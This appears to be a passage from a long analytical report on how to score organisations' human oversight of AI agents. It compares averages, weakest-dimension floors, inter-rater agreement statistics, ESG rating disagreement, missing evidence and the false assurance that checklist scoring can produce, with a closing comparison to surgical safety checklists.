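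The plain average would also have put nearly all of these deployments in the lowest band, below 0.25. The most common profile, shared by 28 of the 35, is 0.25 on three layers and zero on groups of agents, which averages 0.19. The choice of rule did matter at the top of the sample, where an index of 0.125 with a zero layer implies an average of 0.31. But most of the deployments were in the lowest band because companies had published little about any layer.

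The universal zero also needs careful interpretation. Telukunta and colleagues defined the layer and listed the mechanisms that count towards it, such as a register of which agents affect each other. They accept that few companies yet run large groups of agents, which would explain why nobody sells or uses tools for supervising them. They reply that some recorded incidents already involve the layer and that the problem will grow. Even so, a company whose two agents never interact may have little need for the missing mechanisms, yet that zero would still carry most of the weight in its index score.

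The sample also can't show whether 0.6 is the right weight, because every deployment has the same minimum and any weight below 1 puts the 35 in the same order. Telukunta and colleagues present this unchanged order as a sign that their conclusions are robust. That is true of the ranking, but it doesn't support the choice of 0.6.

Telukunta and colleagues call their index "non-compensatory", but high scores on some layers can still partly make up for a low score on another. An organisation that scores 1.00 on three layers and zero on the fourth, which could be human supervision, has an average of 0.75 and an index of 0.30. That is enough to leave the lowest band, and they acknowledge that such an organisation can reach the low end of "controlled", the second of the five levels. A weight of 0.7 on the minimum would have kept it in the lowest band. A's index is also 0.30, so on the same bands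 A would count as "controlled" even though nobody can stop its agents.

Telukunta and colleagues return to the separate layers when they recommend remedies. They say companies need to build tools for groups of agents, deepen their human supervision, adopt existing fleet software, and connect their controls on single agents to the other layers. They call this advice "more actionable" than any single composite score, a judgement that supporters of the dimension profile could cite.

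### Floors in use

*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) sets minimum levels for approving individual agents. It rates an agent and its controls on 12 dimensions, from authority and tool safety to human oversight and business value. At level 0 nobody controls the behaviour, at level 1 control depends on manual work, and at level 2 the company has documented what should happen. At level 3 software enforces the control while the agent runs, and at level 4 the company also monitors it and can reconstruct what happened. An agent should reach level 3 or 4 on every high-risk dimension before it goes into production. Sure designed the scale to avoid false assurance, arguing that an agent can be useful and still unfit for production.

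In one example from *CAGE-1*, an agent receives a request to pay a vendor 75,000 dollars. The requester may create payments but needs a finance manager's approval above 50,000 dollars, and no approval exists. Without the framework's controls, the agent scores 3 for business fitness but 1 for tool safety and 1 for its behaviour when something fails. With them, the agent prepares the payment but holds it, and those last two ratings rise to 4. The case is hypothetical, so the scores illustrate the method but do not test it.

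B's level depends on whether its control is manual or enforced. If its software holds every batch until the supervisor approves it, B probably reaches level 3. If the batch goes out after half an hour whether or not she has looked at it, B depends on her attention and is closer to level 1. *CAGE-1* sets lower requirements for agents that can do little damage, such as one that summarises public answers for customers, so the floor varies with what is at stake. It lets the company decide which dimensions are high-risk, and a company in a hurry could list only a few.

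Defra, the British environment department, has a stricter rule for an AI assessment with 17 dimensions. An organisation earns a level on a dimension only if it meets every criterion at that level and at all the levels below. If it misses one basic criterion, it therefore gets no credit for the more advanced ones it meets. But the rule applies within each dimension, so a low result on one does not lower the other 16. This should suit people who prefer separate ratings but worry that averaging within a dimension will hide a serious gap.

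Ivey Business School's *Governance Readiness Diagnostic* combines a total score with minimum scores on two of its three dimensions. It rates an AI project from 0 to 1 on reversibility, stewardship and criticality, which it compares to a car's brakes, its driver and what is at stake. The total, from 0 to 3, is reversibility + stewardship + (1 − criticality). A total below 1.0 is red, 2.0 or more is green, and anything in between is yellow. However, a project is red whatever its total if reversibility and stewardship are both 0.4 or less, and a green project must also score at least 0.6 on both.

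A project needs good scores on both reversibility and stewardship to be rated green, but it is rated red only if both are poor, so a good score on either is enough to avoid red. A payment agent with 0.2 for reversibility, 0.9 for stewardship and 0.5 for criticality would total 1.6 and be rated yellow, which is generous if nobody can recover the payments. The red override also changes less than it seems to, because a project with 0.4 on both dimensions can total at most 1.8, which is too low for green anyway.

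The most authoritative rule of this kind is in financial reporting. Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor cannot consider a company's internal control over financial reporting effective if it has one material weakness, however good the other controls are. The Securities and Exchange Commission's rules, as reproduced by FindLaw, put the same limit on the company's own managers.

But before auditors call something a material weakness, they consider how likely a control is to let an error through, how large the error could be, and whether other controls compensate. They must also consider whether several lesser faults affecting the same account add up to a material weakness. A score set by the weakest dimension doesn't combine faults in this way, which matters for B, where two partial faults affect the same payment. Its supervisor sees too little to recognise a forged invoice, and if something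 puzzles her at night, the only person she can call may not answer.

The severity of a fault does not depend on whether an error has happened. By that reasoning, A could not defend its arrangements by pointing out that its agents have never paid a fraudster.

This is a good model for rating AI oversight. It allows compensation where the assessor can name the control that would catch the same error, but not in the final verdict. It takes more work than putting six numbers into a formula, and two assessors may disagree about what counts as material.

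### Objections to a limited score

Few organisations may meet a strict standard. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) requires an organisation to meet every threshold on its list, on the grounds that governance is only as mature as its weakest part. In 1,000 simulated runs, between 18.5% and 21.1% of organisations using the paper's own approach reached the second maturity level, depending on their size. No organisation using either of two simpler approaches reached it.

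If most organisations have a serious gap, a score limited by the weakest dimension should fail most of them. Nobody would approve a lift with bad brakes because its lights and doors were good. The objection that such a score is too harsh has more force when the low rating concerns a backup, or when the organisation could fix the problem in a week but the rating stands for a year. Accounting offers a partial remedy for the delay. Under PCAOB's *AS 6115*, a company can ask an auditor to report on whether a particular material weakness still exists. An assessor could do the same for A once its clerk had a freeze button and had used it successfully in a drill.

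Limited scores also lose information. Of the 729 possible profiles, 665 contain at least one weak rating and so score 0. Another 63 score 0.5, and only the profile with six strong ratings scores 1. A customer comparing suppliers would find most of them tied at 0, including both A and companies that were weak on everything. The verdict in financial reporting is just as coarse, since PwC's copy of the commission's staff manual allows managers only two conclusions, effective or not effective.

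The CASE index recovers some of these distinctions by keeping part of the average. Another solution uses the limited score only to decide whether an organisation is acceptable, and publishes the separate dimension ratings for all other purposes. The insurer could refuse to cover any company that fell below the minimum rating for authority, then base the other companies' premiums on their separate ratings. Auditors similarly give a single opinion, but must also describe each material weakness in writing to the company's managers and audit committee.

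Choosing the dimensions is the hardest problem for a score limited by the weakest one, because each one added is another chance to fail. If a company has a 90% chance of meeting the minimum on any one dimension, and the results are independent, it has a 53% chance of passing all six and a 17% chance of passing all 17 on a list as long as Defra's. Whoever writes the list can also decide the result in advance. In the healthcare simulation, one of the simpler approaches revoked credentials too slowly and kept no adequate record of the agents' tool use, and those two failures were enough to keep it below the second level in every run.

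The minimum does have one advantage here, because it doesn't count a repeated dimension twice. In the last example of this kind, splitting visibility into two dimensions changed the averages of A and B, but their minimums would stay at 0 and 0.5.

Adding a dimension can change an organisation's scores a lot. Suppose an assessor adds the overseers' workload and rates B weak on it, because B's night supervisor works twelve-hour shifts alone with nobody to relieve her. B's average falls only from 0.75 to 0.64, but its CASE index falls from 0.60 to 0.26 and its minimum from 0.5 to 0, the same as A's.

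An assessor can avoid an arbitrary list of floors by giving one only to a dimension where they can describe how weakness would lead to serious harm in an organisation that is strong on everything else. Authority easily passes this test, since everyone at A can know about a fraudulent payment while the agent keeps sending money. It is hard to describe such a harm for escalation at B, because the supervisor can freeze the agent without calling anyone. Workload does pass, because the supervisor can't use the freeze switch while asleep, so B deserves its lower score.

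## Whether the ratings and the numbers can be relied on

The tie between A and B at 0.75 depends on scoring partial as exactly halfway between weak and strong, and the assessor could easily have chosen another number. The anchors establish the order of the three ratings but not the distances between them, which an average depends on.

| Score for partial | Organisation A | Organisation B | Ahead |
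|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.63 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Tie |
| 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.88 | B |

B has three partial ratings and A has one, so raising the value of a partial rating helps B more. Either 0.25 or 0.75 is defensible, and the right value probably differs between dimensions. For authority, 0.75 may be about right if any working stop brings most of the benefit. But overseeing one agent does nothing about the other, and even 0.25 may be too high if the unwatched agent handles more money.

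A finer scale doesn't remove the problem. Stelling and colleagues use seven scores from 0 to 100%, with smaller steps at the two ends because they think it takes more precision to tell a bare mention from no mention. That is a sensible reason for uneven spacing, but when the scores are averaged, a rise from 25% to 50% counts two and a half times as much as a rise from 0 to 10%, and nobody has shown that it reduces risk by that much more.

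### Weights, and what to publish about them

Weights can also break the tie in either direction. Doubling the weight on authority puts B ahead by 0.79 to 0.64, but doubling the weight on visibility puts A ahead by 0.79 to 0.71. Doubling coverage or escalation also favours A, doubling timeliness favours B, and doubling independence leaves them tied.

A sensitivity analysis recalculates a score under other reasonable choices. The three values for "partial" and the seven sets of weights (equal, or one dimension doubled) give 21 versions of the comparison. A's average ranges from 0.61 to 0.82 and B's from 0.57 to 0.89. B leads in 11 versions, A leads in eight, and they tie in two. An assessor who publishes a composite score should include these ranges and counts, along with the value of "partial" at which the order changes (0.5 under equal weights). A customer who saw them would know not to choose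 between A and B based on their averages.

The analysis should also report which comparisons stay the same when the scores or weights change. B has a higher minimum than A whatever score the assessor gives "partial", provided it scores higher than "weak". And an organisation that is at least as good as another on every dimension can't have a lower average, whatever the weights.

The aggregation rule needs the same test. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) rates the security of five open-source AI projects from the files in their code repositories. Its main rule treats some controls as essential and lets others substitute for each other. It also tests a permissive rule, under which any relevant control can replace another, and a strict rule, under which the weakest control sets the score. The projects rank in the same order under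 the main and permissive rules, so the ranking did not depend on which of those two was used. Under the strict rule, all five got the worst possible score and kept it even after the researchers raised a set of controls to the top level. On this evidence, a minimum would have been useless for comparing the projects or showing that improvement.

### How often two assessors agree

All these calculations take the ratings as given, but another assessor might have rated A's timeliness weak instead of partial. The usual check is to have two assessors rate the same things independently and count how often they agree. Some of that agreement happens by chance, since two assessors who rate nearly everything strong will often match even if neither reads the evidence. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement.

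Huang and colleagues had two assessors score 15 controls in each of two projects, from 0 (weakest) to 3 (strongest). Their published scores give this table:

| | Second assessor: 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor: 0 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 30 |

The two assessors gave the same score to 18 of the 30 controls, shown along the diagonal, so they agreed 60% of the time. Chance agreement is how often they would have matched if each had assigned their own set of scores to the controls at random. The first assessor gave a 0 to 13 controls and the second to 12, so both would give a 0 about 17% of the time (13/30 × 12/30). Adding the same calculation for the other three scores brings chance agreement to 32%.

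kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.60 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32) = 0.41

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These assessors achieved about two fifths of the possible agreement beyond chance.

Eleven of their 12 disagreements were by a single level, but the basic formula penalises these as much as a gap between 0 and 3. Weighted versions of kappa penalise wide gaps more. For the same 30 pairs, kappa is 0.58 if the penalty grows in proportion to the gap and 0.73 if it grows with the square of the gap. Choosing between these penalties again requires a judgement about how far apart the ranks are.

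An assessor can therefore choose the most flattering version unless somebody fixes the choice beforehand. *Beyond Training* (2026), which rates seven mechanisms for governing AI, fixed it in the instructions to its raters. It reports 0.74 for the chosen version and 0.63 and 0.53 for the others. It also notes that changing one rating would move the 0.74 by about 0.13. The six ratings of A would be far too few for a useful kappa, so an assessor has to pool ratings from many organisations.

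Kappa can also look too low when nearly everything deserves the same rating, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) points out. Suppose two assessors each rate 95 of 100 suppliers weak on authority and the other five partial, and they agree on 94. They would be expected to agree on 90.5 by chance, so kappa is only 0.37. It is best to publish the raw agreement alongside kappa.

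In the study by Huang and colleagues, disagreements clustered where a project's documents described a practice but no file showed that anyone carried it out. For example, one assessor might give credit for a description of security scanning while the other looked for an automatic scan. Anchors that specify which kind of evidence counts should prevent some of these disagreements.

### Agreement in published AI ratings

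Some ratings of AI developers are published with figures for how often the raters agreed. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scores what developers disclose about their models, using 100 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers scored ten companies independently and agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 ratings, with a kappa of 0.67. Raw agreement was 85.3% in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) and 89.4% in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Yes-or-no questions about published documents are probably among the easiest things to rate.

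In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), volunteers rated how developers and others report on the social impacts of models. Pairs of raters agreed exactly on 85.4% of 390 double-checked ratings. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that can handle many raters, was 0.75 for reports issued with a model's release and 0.83 for later ones. By Krippendorff's rule of thumb, values above 0.8 are preferable and 0.667 is the minimum for tentative conclusions.

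Several of the scores closest to oversight have no figure for agreement between raters. Stelling and colleagues had one researcher score each criterion before others reviewed the result. Those reviewers started from somebody else's score, so they weren't independent and their agreement can't be used to calculate kappa. The Future of Life Institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential, and Rost did all his ratings alone. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) had a panel score vendors on nine dimensions but did not keep each rater's scores, and it lists this as something to correct. The ratings may still be good, but a reader can't tell how much a different assessor would have changed them.

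### An automated assessor in Washington

Software could make ratings more consistent. For the master's thesis *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems* at the University of Washington, Bhaladhare (2026) built a tool that uses a language model to read an organisation's evidence and score 30 controls from 0 to 5. Bhaladhare tested it on three invented organisations of low, moderate and high maturity. A graduate student with audit experience and a compliance professional scored the same 90 controls, 30 for each organisation, without seeing the tool's results.

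The two people gave identical scores on 65 of the 90 controls, or 72.2%. The tool agreed with their consensus on 73, or 81.1%, which Bhaladhare takes as a sign of strong calibration. But the tool's test was easier, because it only had to come within half a point of the two people's average. If one person gave a 3 and the other a 4, that counted as a disagreement between them, but the tool could match their consensus with either score.

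The thesis does not report kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance. For the high-maturity organisation, a bank, kappa could not have exceeded 0.19, given how the tool and the compliance professional distributed their scores. The tool gave 29 of the bank's 30 controls a 4 and the other a 5. The professional gave 22 of the 30 a 4, so giving every control a 4 would have matched the professional's scores 73% of the time.

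The human scores are also an imperfect benchmark, because both assessors knew Bhaladhare personally and saw the expected range of scores before they started. The thesis also reports overall scores of 23%, 33% and 71% for the three organisations, but the average scores in its results table (0.80, 2.20 and 4.03 out of 5) convert to 16%, 44% and 81%. The 81.1% figure is therefore weak evidence that such a tool can replace an assessor.

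For two controls at the low-maturity organisation, privacy and adversarial testing, the only evidence was an unsupported claim. Both human assessors found the claims plausible and gave a 3, while the tool gave a 1, which is closer to the PCAOB's rule that asking alone is never enough. Two assessors can agree because they are lenient in the same way, so even a high kappa wouldn't prove that their ratings were right.

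### What happened with sustainability ratings

Investors have used ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance for decades, and researchers have studied disagreements between these ratings in far more detail than anyone has studied AI oversight ratings. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared the scores that six agencies, including MSCI and S&P Global, gave the same 924 companies.

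The correlation between two agencies' overall scores averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated. Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99. Governance scores had the lowest average correlation, at 0.30. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement among raters, was 0.55 for the overall scores, which is below the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

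To find out where the disagreement came from, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and labour practices, and estimated how much weight each agency gave to each category. This let them calculate how far two agencies would still differ if they used the same categories, or the same weights.

| Source of disagreement | Share | ESG example | Equivalent for A and B |
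|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | One assessor rates A's timeliness partial, another weak |
| Scope | 38% | One agency considers lobbying and another does not | One assessor includes the overseers' workload |
| Weight | 6% | Labour practices count for more at one agency | One assessor doubles the weight of authority |

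The exact shares depend on the method. A second calculation made scope as important as measurement, but weights mattered little in both. Doubling one weight was still enough to put either A or B ahead, because they are tied and have opposite strengths, so almost any change can separate them. That won't be true of most pairs of companies.

Publishing a separate rating for each dimension instead of one overall score removes disagreement about weights, which was the smallest part of the agencies' disagreement. Disagreement about measurement remains, because it is in the separate ratings. Anyone can look up whether a company's chair and chief executive are different people, yet the agencies' scores on this correlated at only 0.59. On lobbying, two agencies' scores were negatively correlated, so a company that did well with one tended to do badly with the other.

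Agencies also agreed less on single categories than on totals. The average correlation was 0.36 for water and 0.38 for energy, but 0.53 for the environmental score as a whole. One explanation Berg and colleagues offer is that errors in different categories partly cancel out when an agency combines them. This is a good argument for composites. The best reply from supporters of profiles is that readers can at least see which rating is in dispute.

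A score limited by the weakest dimension has the opposite problem, because one wrong rating can determine it. Suppose an assessor has a 10% chance of wrongly marking each of B's three partial ratings as weak, and the errors are independent. B's minimum then has a 27% chance of falling from 0.5 to 0, whereas each such error would lower its average by only 0.08. A floor rule on authority alone is less vulnerable, since only an error in the authority rating can wrongly trigger it. If the budget allows a second assessor for just one dimension, it should be authority.

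Some of the errors are systematic. Berg and colleagues found that a company with a high score in one category tended to get high scores from the same agency in the others, possibly because analysts specialise in companies and form an overall impression of each. This "halo effect" explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. A's excellent records could have the same effect on an assessor who then rates its independence. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* treats very consistent scores across unrelated dimensions as a warning sign. Having one person rate authority at every company and another rate visibility might help, although the ESG study did not test that.

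The comparison with ESG ratings has limits, because the ESG agencies chose their own indicators. Two assessors using the same anchors should agree more, as happened with the transparency index. The comparison fits better when separate organisations publish rival scores. For instance, Stelling and colleagues score Meta and Google DeepMind almost equally, but AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Much of that difference again comes from differences in scope.

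Noisy ratings may still be useful. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) find that ESG scores contain information, especially about how they relate to stock returns. They oppose standardising the ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure, make it easier for firms to manipulate and discourage improvement. The same could happen if a regulator imposed one official oversight scale now. If the regulator waits, however, buyers will keep seeing scores they can't compare.

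### When the evidence is missing

Assessors also have to decide what to do when they can't get the evidence for a rating. They can score the dimension as if the property were absent, leave it out of the average, or mark it unknown and report a range. For example, A might refuse to show its IT contract and login settings, so the assessor can't tell whether anyone can stop the agents. Or A might cooperate but have lost the document that sets out its escalation route, even though the route is strong.

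| Missing evidence | Scored as absent | Left out | Marked unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Authority (really weak) | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.92 |
| Escalation (really strong) | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.58 to 0.75 |

Leaving the dimension out rewards A for hiding its worst weakness. Its average rises from 0.75 to 0.90, its minimum rises from 0 to 0.5, and a floor rule on authority can't be applied. Scoring missing evidence as absent removes that reward and gives A a reason to find the lost document. But A still has no reason to reveal the contract, because the weakness scores zero whether A hides it or admits it.

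Published methods tend to make the strict choice. Stelling and colleagues give 0% for anything a framework doesn't mention. They accept that this may underrate companies with good practices but sparse documents, but argue that companies should publish these practices. Huang and colleagues give unclear cases the lower score. Even Berg and colleagues set missing category scores to zero when estimating the agencies' weights, which assumes that a missing score means poor performance. The strict choice is reasonable when an organisation could easily have supplied the evidence. It is less fair to a small firm that keeps few records, or to one with a good reason for confidentiality. Bhaladhare notes that companies may withhold incident reports or security test results because sending them to an outside AI provider could create legal or commercial risks.

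It is right to leave out a dimension that doesn't apply, but somebody has to check that it doesn't. An early version of Bhaladhare's tool assumed that public chatbots and financial advice systems never search a company's stored documents, so it skipped two controls even for those that did. Bhaladhare corrected this before the main test. In that test, the tool correctly scored the evidence it received, but seven controls scored too low because the person running the session didn't upload the right evidence, although it was in the files. In one case the person uploaded the wrong file and the tool gave a 1.

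Marking a dimension "unknown" is the most accurate choice, but it works only if readers don't give the organisation the benefit of the doubt. A customer who took the middle of A's range for the hidden contract would credit A with 0.83, so A would still benefit from hiding the contract. For a dimension with a floor, it is safer to treat "unknown" as a fail until the organisation supplies the evidence.

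Assessors can reduce the number of unknowns by showing organisations their draft ratings. When the 2025 transparency index did this, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 of the 100 indicators. The two researchers had disagreed on about 11 indicators per company, so missing information may have mattered more than differences in judgement. If A still kept its contract secret after seeing a draft, its profile could read: "Authority to intervene: unknown. A declined to show who can suspend the agents' logins."

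## How checklist scoring produces false assurance

A customer that cannot see A's IT contract may settle for a questionnaire. Suppose a large retailer asks each of its suppliers 20 yes-or-no questions about their AI agents and accepts any supplier that scores at least 80%. A answers truthfully.

| Topic | Items | A's score |
|---|---|---|
| People | A current list of agents; a named owner for each; a named overseer for each; training for overseers; overseers from outside the department that runs the agents | 5 of 5 |
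| Paperwork | A written oversight policy; staff signatures on it; a risk assessment before launch; a spending limit; a monthly report to a senior manager | 5 of 5 |
| Records | A log of every payment; the invoice next to each payment; the matching order; a daily review; logs kept for a year | 5 of 5 |
| Response | A named person who receives reports of problems; a deadline for answering them; a written procedure for suspending an agent's login; an overseer who can stop an agent at once; a test of that stop in the past year | 3 of 5 |

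A scores 18 out of 20, or 90%, although nobody at the company can stop an agent before the next working day. A earns one of those 18 points for its procedure for suspending a login, which is the procedure that takes so long. B lacks an overseer for its refund agent, a deadline for escalation, and a log that shows the invoice and the order. It scores 80% if it does everything else on the list. The retailer would therefore rank A above B, even though only B can stop a fraudulent payment.

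False assurance is confidence in oversight that the evidence behind a rating does not support. It can arise without anyone lying. All of A's answers are true, but the retailer wrongly concludes from them that A has its agents under control. This does harm when somebody relies on that conclusion, for example if an insurer sees the 90% score and skips its own inspection.

### Counting the person in the loop

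The retailer's list gives a point for a named overseer, whether or not she catches anything. Many governments have treated human reviewers in a similar way. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms. They are 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two disputed kinds of risk assessment in the United States. Canada, for instance, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk AI system. Washington State allows some uses of facial recognition only if high-impact decisions receive "meaningful human review".

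Green found that policymakers rarely cite evidence that people can perform the oversight their policies require. When they do cite research, they usually do so to warn that people rely too heavily on an algorithm's advice. He concludes that the vast majority of studies suggest people cannot reliably perform this oversight.

He also argues that a reviewer who can't catch errors may be worse than no reviewer. Officials find it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm when a safeguard seems to be in place, and the agency and its vendor can later blame the reviewer, who at A would be the clerk.

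This evidence has limits for A and B. Green reviewed other people's research before companies had payment agents like these. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a recommendation to release a defendant before trial. Matching a payment to an invoice is probably easier than that, so we can't infer the clerk's error rate from studies of judges. But his review is a good reason to withhold credit for a named overseer until somebody has measured how many bad payments she catches. Green likewise proposes that a government agency should have to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval before using it.

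### Taking activity for control

Most of A's other points are for documents and routines. In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) tried to measure how often such documents and routines lead to anything useful by testing NIST's AI Risk Management Framework in a simulated lending company.

GPT-5.5, a language model, played one of four roles: senior executive, line executive, middle manager or owner of the AI system. It was asked to apply the framework to one of three problems: a poorly justified decision against a borrower, signs of unequal lending to a protected group, or staff who relied too much on the AI. The AI in the scenario was either a model that scores loan risk or a language-model assistant for staff who assess loans. GPT-5.5 gave five responses for each of the 24 combinations, 120 in total.

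A language model then scored each response in a separate step, using three criteria. The first was whether the character could turn the framework into suitable tasks for the role. The second was whether this work had governance value, meaning that it improved the organisation's ability to notice problems, make decisions or correct mistakes. The third was whether the work would plausibly make a harm less likely or less serious.

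| AI system | Suitable tasks | Governance value | Plausible risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-scoring model | 60 of 60 | 27 of 60 | 17 of 60 |
| Language-model assistant | 60 of 60 | 30 of 60 | 5 of 60 |
| Total | 120 of 120 | 57 of 120 | 22 of 120 |

A checklist of tasks and responsible people would have passed all 120 responses, but fewer than one in five plausibly reduced a risk.

Governance value depended heavily on the character's position. All 30 senior executives achieved it, compared with 18 of the 30 line executives, six of the middle managers and three of the system owners. Simons and Broniatowski attribute this to authority. The people closest to the system often see a problem first but may be unable to pause the system or pay for a repair. A's clerk is in the same position. When staff relied too much on the language-model assistant, seven of the 20 responses had governance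 value and none plausibly reduced the risk.

Each response was also scored on whether it translated the framework into work for the role, assigned responsibility, produced something useful to another level of the organisation, and connected with someone who had the authority to act. The lowest of the four scores became the score for the whole chain, because good local work could not make up for a missing link to authority.

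These numbers come from one language model's responses, as scored by a language model, and don't measure how often real companies fail. The scorer was told to treat risk reduction as a further step beyond governance value, so it is unsurprising that no response achieved risk reduction without governance value. "Plausible" risk reduction is also a judgement about a text, since the test involved no actual loans or losses. Simons and Broniatowski call the scoring diagnostic rather than a validated measure, and want to repeat the test with people and several raters.

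The perfect score for suitable tasks may be the most relevant result for anyone who rates documents. If a language model can produce a sensible set of tasks and responsibilities every time, any supplier can have good paperwork within a day. A well-written oversight policy used to suggest that somebody had at least spent time thinking about oversight, but it is now much weaker evidence of that.

### Marking your own work

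The retailer never visited A, so whoever filled in the questionnaire decided what counted as training and how recent a "current" list had to be. If the purchasing department filled it in, the people who take credit for the agents' savings also rated how well the agents were supervised.

In 2020, an expert group set up by the European Commission published the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI), a well-known tool that organisations use to assess their own systems under seven headings, including human oversight, transparency and accountability. *From Trustworthy AI to Superintelligence Governance* (2026) draws on SHAPES, a project that tried the list on AI for health care and ageing in several European countries. The results depended heavily on the assessing team's expertise, risk awareness and incentives, which made it hard to compare systems or organisations.

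When the project combined the available results, transparency had the best result. The paper links this to ALTAI's questions about documentation and explanation. Transparency may also have done well because a team can improve its answers by writing more, whereas better human oversight may require new permissions or extra staff.

This is fairly weak evidence, because the paper has not been peer reviewed and reinterprets lessons the project had already reported, without adding new data. The paper also credits ALTAI's questions with leading teams to spell out responsibilities and oversight arrangements that nobody had written down, and with bringing health professionals and project managers into the discussion. The expert group intended the list for this kind of reflection, not for certification. A generous self-assessment does little harm in a workshop, but it gives false assurance when a customer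 treats it as an assessor's judgement.

Self-assessment can go wrong even without false answers, according to *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey of auditing methods for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit. A company can choose the tests most likely to go well, publicise the good results and say little about the bad ones. Bogen also cites research finding that companies often fail to act on bad results from their own evaluations, so even a frank self-assessment doesn't guarantee that problems get fixed.

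### Raising the score and leaving the control alone

Suppose the retailer raises its threshold to 95%, so A needs one more point. To install a real freeze switch, A would have to renegotiate the IT contract and change the agents' login settings. It could instead put a red button on the clerk's screen that emails the contractor. The clerk can press it at once, so A now answers "yes" to the question about stopping an agent. A then tests the button, the contractor suspends the login the next morning, and A claims the last point too. A now scores 100%, but the agents would still go on making payments until the next working day.

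Bogen warns that optimising a chosen metric can distract an organisation from the cause of a problem, until the metric loses its meaning. Simons and Broniatowski expect organisations to prefer the visible parts of a framework, such as meetings, dashboards and policies, to more demanding ones, such as moving authority or delaying a launch. They ran a simulation and did not observe any organisation doing this, but A's red button shows why it would be tempting.

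The retailer can make this harder by asking about a result instead of a feature. For example, it could ask, "How long after your overseer decides to stop an agent could the agent still make a payment?" An honest answer from A would be that a decision on Friday evening may not take effect until Monday. A could still give a false answer, but it could no longer get the point for a button that only sends an email.

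### A score that outlives the system

In the SHAPES pilots, teams usually completed ALTAI at particular points in time, while the AI systems kept changing. Answers that were correct when given could be wrong a few months later.

The same could happen to B without anyone deciding to weaken its oversight. Suppose its freeze switch works by suspending one login, and an assessor inspects it in September and rates authority as strong. In November the software supplier moves the agent to a new login, and nobody updates the switch. The supervisor's screen and the rating stay the same, so she discovers that the switch no longer works when she presses it and the payments continue.

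Staff also move on. For *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) interviewed people about an AI tool that helps a public agency allocate housing support. One interviewee said three successive teams had worked on the tool, and another struggled to answer questions about work from long ago. An assessor who returns after two years may therefore get worse answers than the first time, even from people who want to help.

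Outside researchers may also not realise that a company has changed its system. Bogen recommends that assessors state which version they examined. For B, the assessor could also list the events that would cancel the rating, such as a new login, a new model, a higher spending limit or an additional agent. B would have to report these events, and the retailer would need to ask now and then whether any had occurred.

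### What surgeons did with a checklist

Some checklists do seem to prevent serious harm. The best-known evidence comes from eight hospitals, from Toronto to Ifakara in Tanzania, that introduced the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist. The operating team confirms the items aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. For instance, they check the patient's identity, discuss how much blood the patient may lose and make sure that no sponges are missing.

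*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed. At the four hospitals in rich countries, complications fell clearly, but deaths fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that chance could explain.

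Ontario later made surgical checklists mandatory. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used administrative health records to compare operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each one adopted a checklist. Almost all the hospitals reported using the checklist more than 90% of the time, but according to the figures in Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*, the changes were tiny and not statistically significant.

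| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Complications, before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| How the list arrived | A local leader, training and a visit from the researchers | A policy for the whole province |
| Evidence of use | Records of six safety steps for each patient | The hospitals' own reports |

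The Ontario study was large enough to detect an effect like the one found in 2009. It covered 109,341 operations before adoption alone, so the researchers would almost certainly have noticed if deaths had fallen by nearly half. A small benefit is still possible.

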